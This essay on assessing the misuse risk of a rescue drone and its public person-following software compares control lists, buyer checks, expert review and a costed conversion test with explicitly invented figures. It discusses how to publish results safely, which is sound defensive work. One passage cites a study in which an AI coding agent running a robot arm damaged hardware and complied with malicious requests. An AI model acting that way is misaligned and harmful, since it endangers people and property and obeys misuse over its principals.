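An official using a control list would compare the drone's 40-minute endurance with the American legal limit of three hours and find that no national-security controls apply. An official who judges the buyer would approve an order from a mountain rescue service but question a new trading firm that wants 200 drones. Neither official would learn anything about someone who downloads the software.

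Expert reviewers would focus on that software. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open robot models become more "misuse-ready" as they work across more kinds of machine, because misusing them takes less engineering. This software is mature, documented and public, so reviewers using Righetti and Boulanin's matrix might agree on a likelihood of 3. If one rates the severity of stalking as 1 and another as 2, their scores are 3 and 6, and they could easily disagree about publishing the person-following module.

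These three views give their answers without anyone flying the drone. The other two need an estimate of the repurposing cost.

### Running the assessment

The evaluator starts by naming an actor and a harm threshold. Here the actor is a small group that can hire one robotics engineer at $150 an hour, and the threshold is keeping an unwilling person in view for ten minutes in eight out of ten trials. The evaluator then compares the drone's functions with those needed to meet the threshold.

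| Function | In the drone as sold | Needed for this threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting people | Yes | Yes |
| Following someone in the open | Yes | Yes |
| Flying for at least ten minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling the chosen person from others | Partly | Yes |
| Finding the person again after losing sight | No | Yes |
| Injuring someone | No | No |

Most of the work is therefore in the fourth and fifth rows. A threshold that involved injury would need a separate assessment, and this one can't be used to estimate how much work reaching that threshold would take.

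Before anyone starts programming, the evaluator records the harms the drone can be used for without modification. An owner can use the drone as sold to hover over a neighbour's garden or follow someone across an open field. A rescue worker who borrows one from the station can do the same at no cost.

In the attempt, teams get a fixed budget to try to make a simulated drone keep a small wheeled robot in view while the robot changes course and passes behind obstacles. This substitute task tests the missing function without anyone building a tool for following people. Each team's log should show its score at each level of spending.

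Simulation is a sensible first test because crashes do no damage and many trials can be run. Ten trials are too few for this threshold, since a drone that succeeds 60% of the time would still pass about one test in six. With 200 simulated trials, the margin of error is about five or six percentage points. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) provides some evidence that problems found in simulation also occur on physical robots. It reports that an AI coding agent running a physical robot arm showed the same kinds of failure as in simulation, including damage to hardware and compliance with malicious requests. The physical test covered five tasks with one trial each, so it can't show that success rates match. The evaluator would still need some outdoor flights, perhaps with a volunteer who has agreed to be followed and can stop the test.

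The evaluator next considers substitutes for the search drone. Consumer drones have followed their owners for years. MIT Technology Review's *AI-Powered Drone Will Follow You Around and Take Pictures* described an early version of Skydio's drone, which could mix up two people when a human observer would too. TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest without GPS* (2026) reports on a university drone that weaves between trees to keep up with someone. The university drone looks like a strong substitute, but the evidence is a 44-second video and the threshold is ten minutes. The evaluator has to run the same test on each serious candidate.

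The search drone's software is public, so somebody could also install it on a cheaper drone. The evaluator therefore gives three teams of each kind of actor the same three options and reports the quickest success. The costs below include the drone and the engineer's time.

| Invented results | Search drone ($6,000) | Consumer drone ($1,200) with other public software | Consumer drone ($1,200) with the search drone's software |
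| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small group, $150 an hour | 25 hours, $9,750 | 45 hours, $7,950 | 30 hours, $5,700 |
| Large organisation, $30 an hour | 15 hours, $6,450 | 20 hours, $1,800 | 18 hours, $1,740 |
| Untrained person with an AI coding agent, 80-hour limit | 60 hours | No success | 75 hours |

Selling the machine adds no danger from the small group, which already has a cheaper way to cause harm without it. Publishing the software does add danger, because it lowers the group's cost from $7,950 to $5,700. A large organisation saves only $60. The untrained person, whose own hours are free, gains the most, because they can succeed within 80 hours only with the published software. An evaluator who tested only the large organisation would have called the release harmless.

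These figures cover only the simulated work. If outdoor testing adds 10 to 40 hours and $500 to $2,000 in parts, and the slowest team took 70 hours on the simulated part of the cheapest option, the small group's cost ranges from $7,700 to $19,700. The upper figure is for a group that struggles. The true repurposing cost could be below $7,700.

The result also needs an expiry date, since coding agents keep reducing the time it takes to write software. Six months seems reasonable for this drone. The evaluator should repeat the test sooner if somebody publishes a better person-following module or releases a cheaper drone that can run the current module.

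### Where the five answers conflict

| View | What it asks | Answer for the invented drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical properties | Does it cross a limit? | No national-security controls in the United States |
| Buyer and use | Does the order make sense? | Sell to rescue services, question the trading firm |
| Expert review | Could someone misuse the release? | Reviewers disagree about the following module |
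| Attempted conversion | What did it take? | $7,700 to $19,700 for a small group, by the cheapest route found |
| Added danger | What does it save a misuser? | The machine saves the small group nothing, and the software saves it $2,250 |

The result from the control list is the most reassuring, but for a reason that has little to do with the harm. The drone's forty-minute endurance is four times what the threshold requires, so a maker could halve it without making the drone any less useful to a stalker.

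The last two rows are consistent, because the drone can be easy to convert even if the machine itself does not make the small group more dangerous. Blocking the sale would deprive rescuers of a useful drone, and the group would buy a consumer model instead. But a regulator who looked only at the danger added by the machine would miss the software, which helps both the group and the untrained person.

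Because the buyer checks also apply to the machine, they are strictest where this drone adds least. On these invented numbers, the best decision is probably to sell the drone with ordinary checks and release the following module only to users who identify themselves. Rescue teams would then find it harder to improve each other's code, and the restriction might only delay wider access, since one customer could leak the module. The best decision could change if other public software already did as well, because restricting the module would then inconvenience rescuers without protecting anyone.

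### Publishing the result without helping misusers

A published assessment could help the people it is meant to stop. Even if the method is not described, they can learn from a table of named products which one to buy. Suppose five similar drones are on sale, and a certain conversion takes 25 hours on one and 100 hours on each of the others. Someone choosing at random would need 85 hours on average, so a ranking by name would save them 60 hours. The list of missing functions is also sensitive, because someone planning misuse could see from it where to start.

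Secrecy also has drawbacks. A rescue service can't choose the drone that is hardest to misuse if nobody will say which it is, and makers have less reason to fix weaknesses that stay private. Dramatic claims circulate anyway, under titles such as *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). A careful test showing that a conversion was difficult could correct an exaggerated story, but only if people could read the results.

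An evaluator can give different readers different amounts of detail. The public version might state the actor, a general description of the harm, a broad cost range and the expiry date, but leave out the routes and the list of missing functions. The maker would get the full findings first, with time to fix what it can. A regulator and an independent reviewer would also need the full method. For products already in use, the evaluator could publish whether each one meets a minimum standard, without ranking those that fail.

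Other researchers will want the simulation and the teams' code. Righetti and Boulanin suggest controlling access to risky repositories by requiring users to prove their identity through a trusted source and state what they intend to do, as companies that sell synthetic genes already do. They also want clear rules so that laboratories, companies and governments can't use such controls as an excuse to close off their research. The same risk exists here, because a maker with a bad result has an interest in calling it too dangerous to publish. An independent reviewer should therefore decide what to withhold, and the public version should be marked as incomplete.

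The timing of an assessment matters more for open software than for machines. A maker can update drones it has already sold, provided their owners install the update, so withholding the findings for a few months may protect people. Once strangers have downloaded a program, withholding the findings protects potential victims only if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence, so the best time to assess the software is before it goes online.
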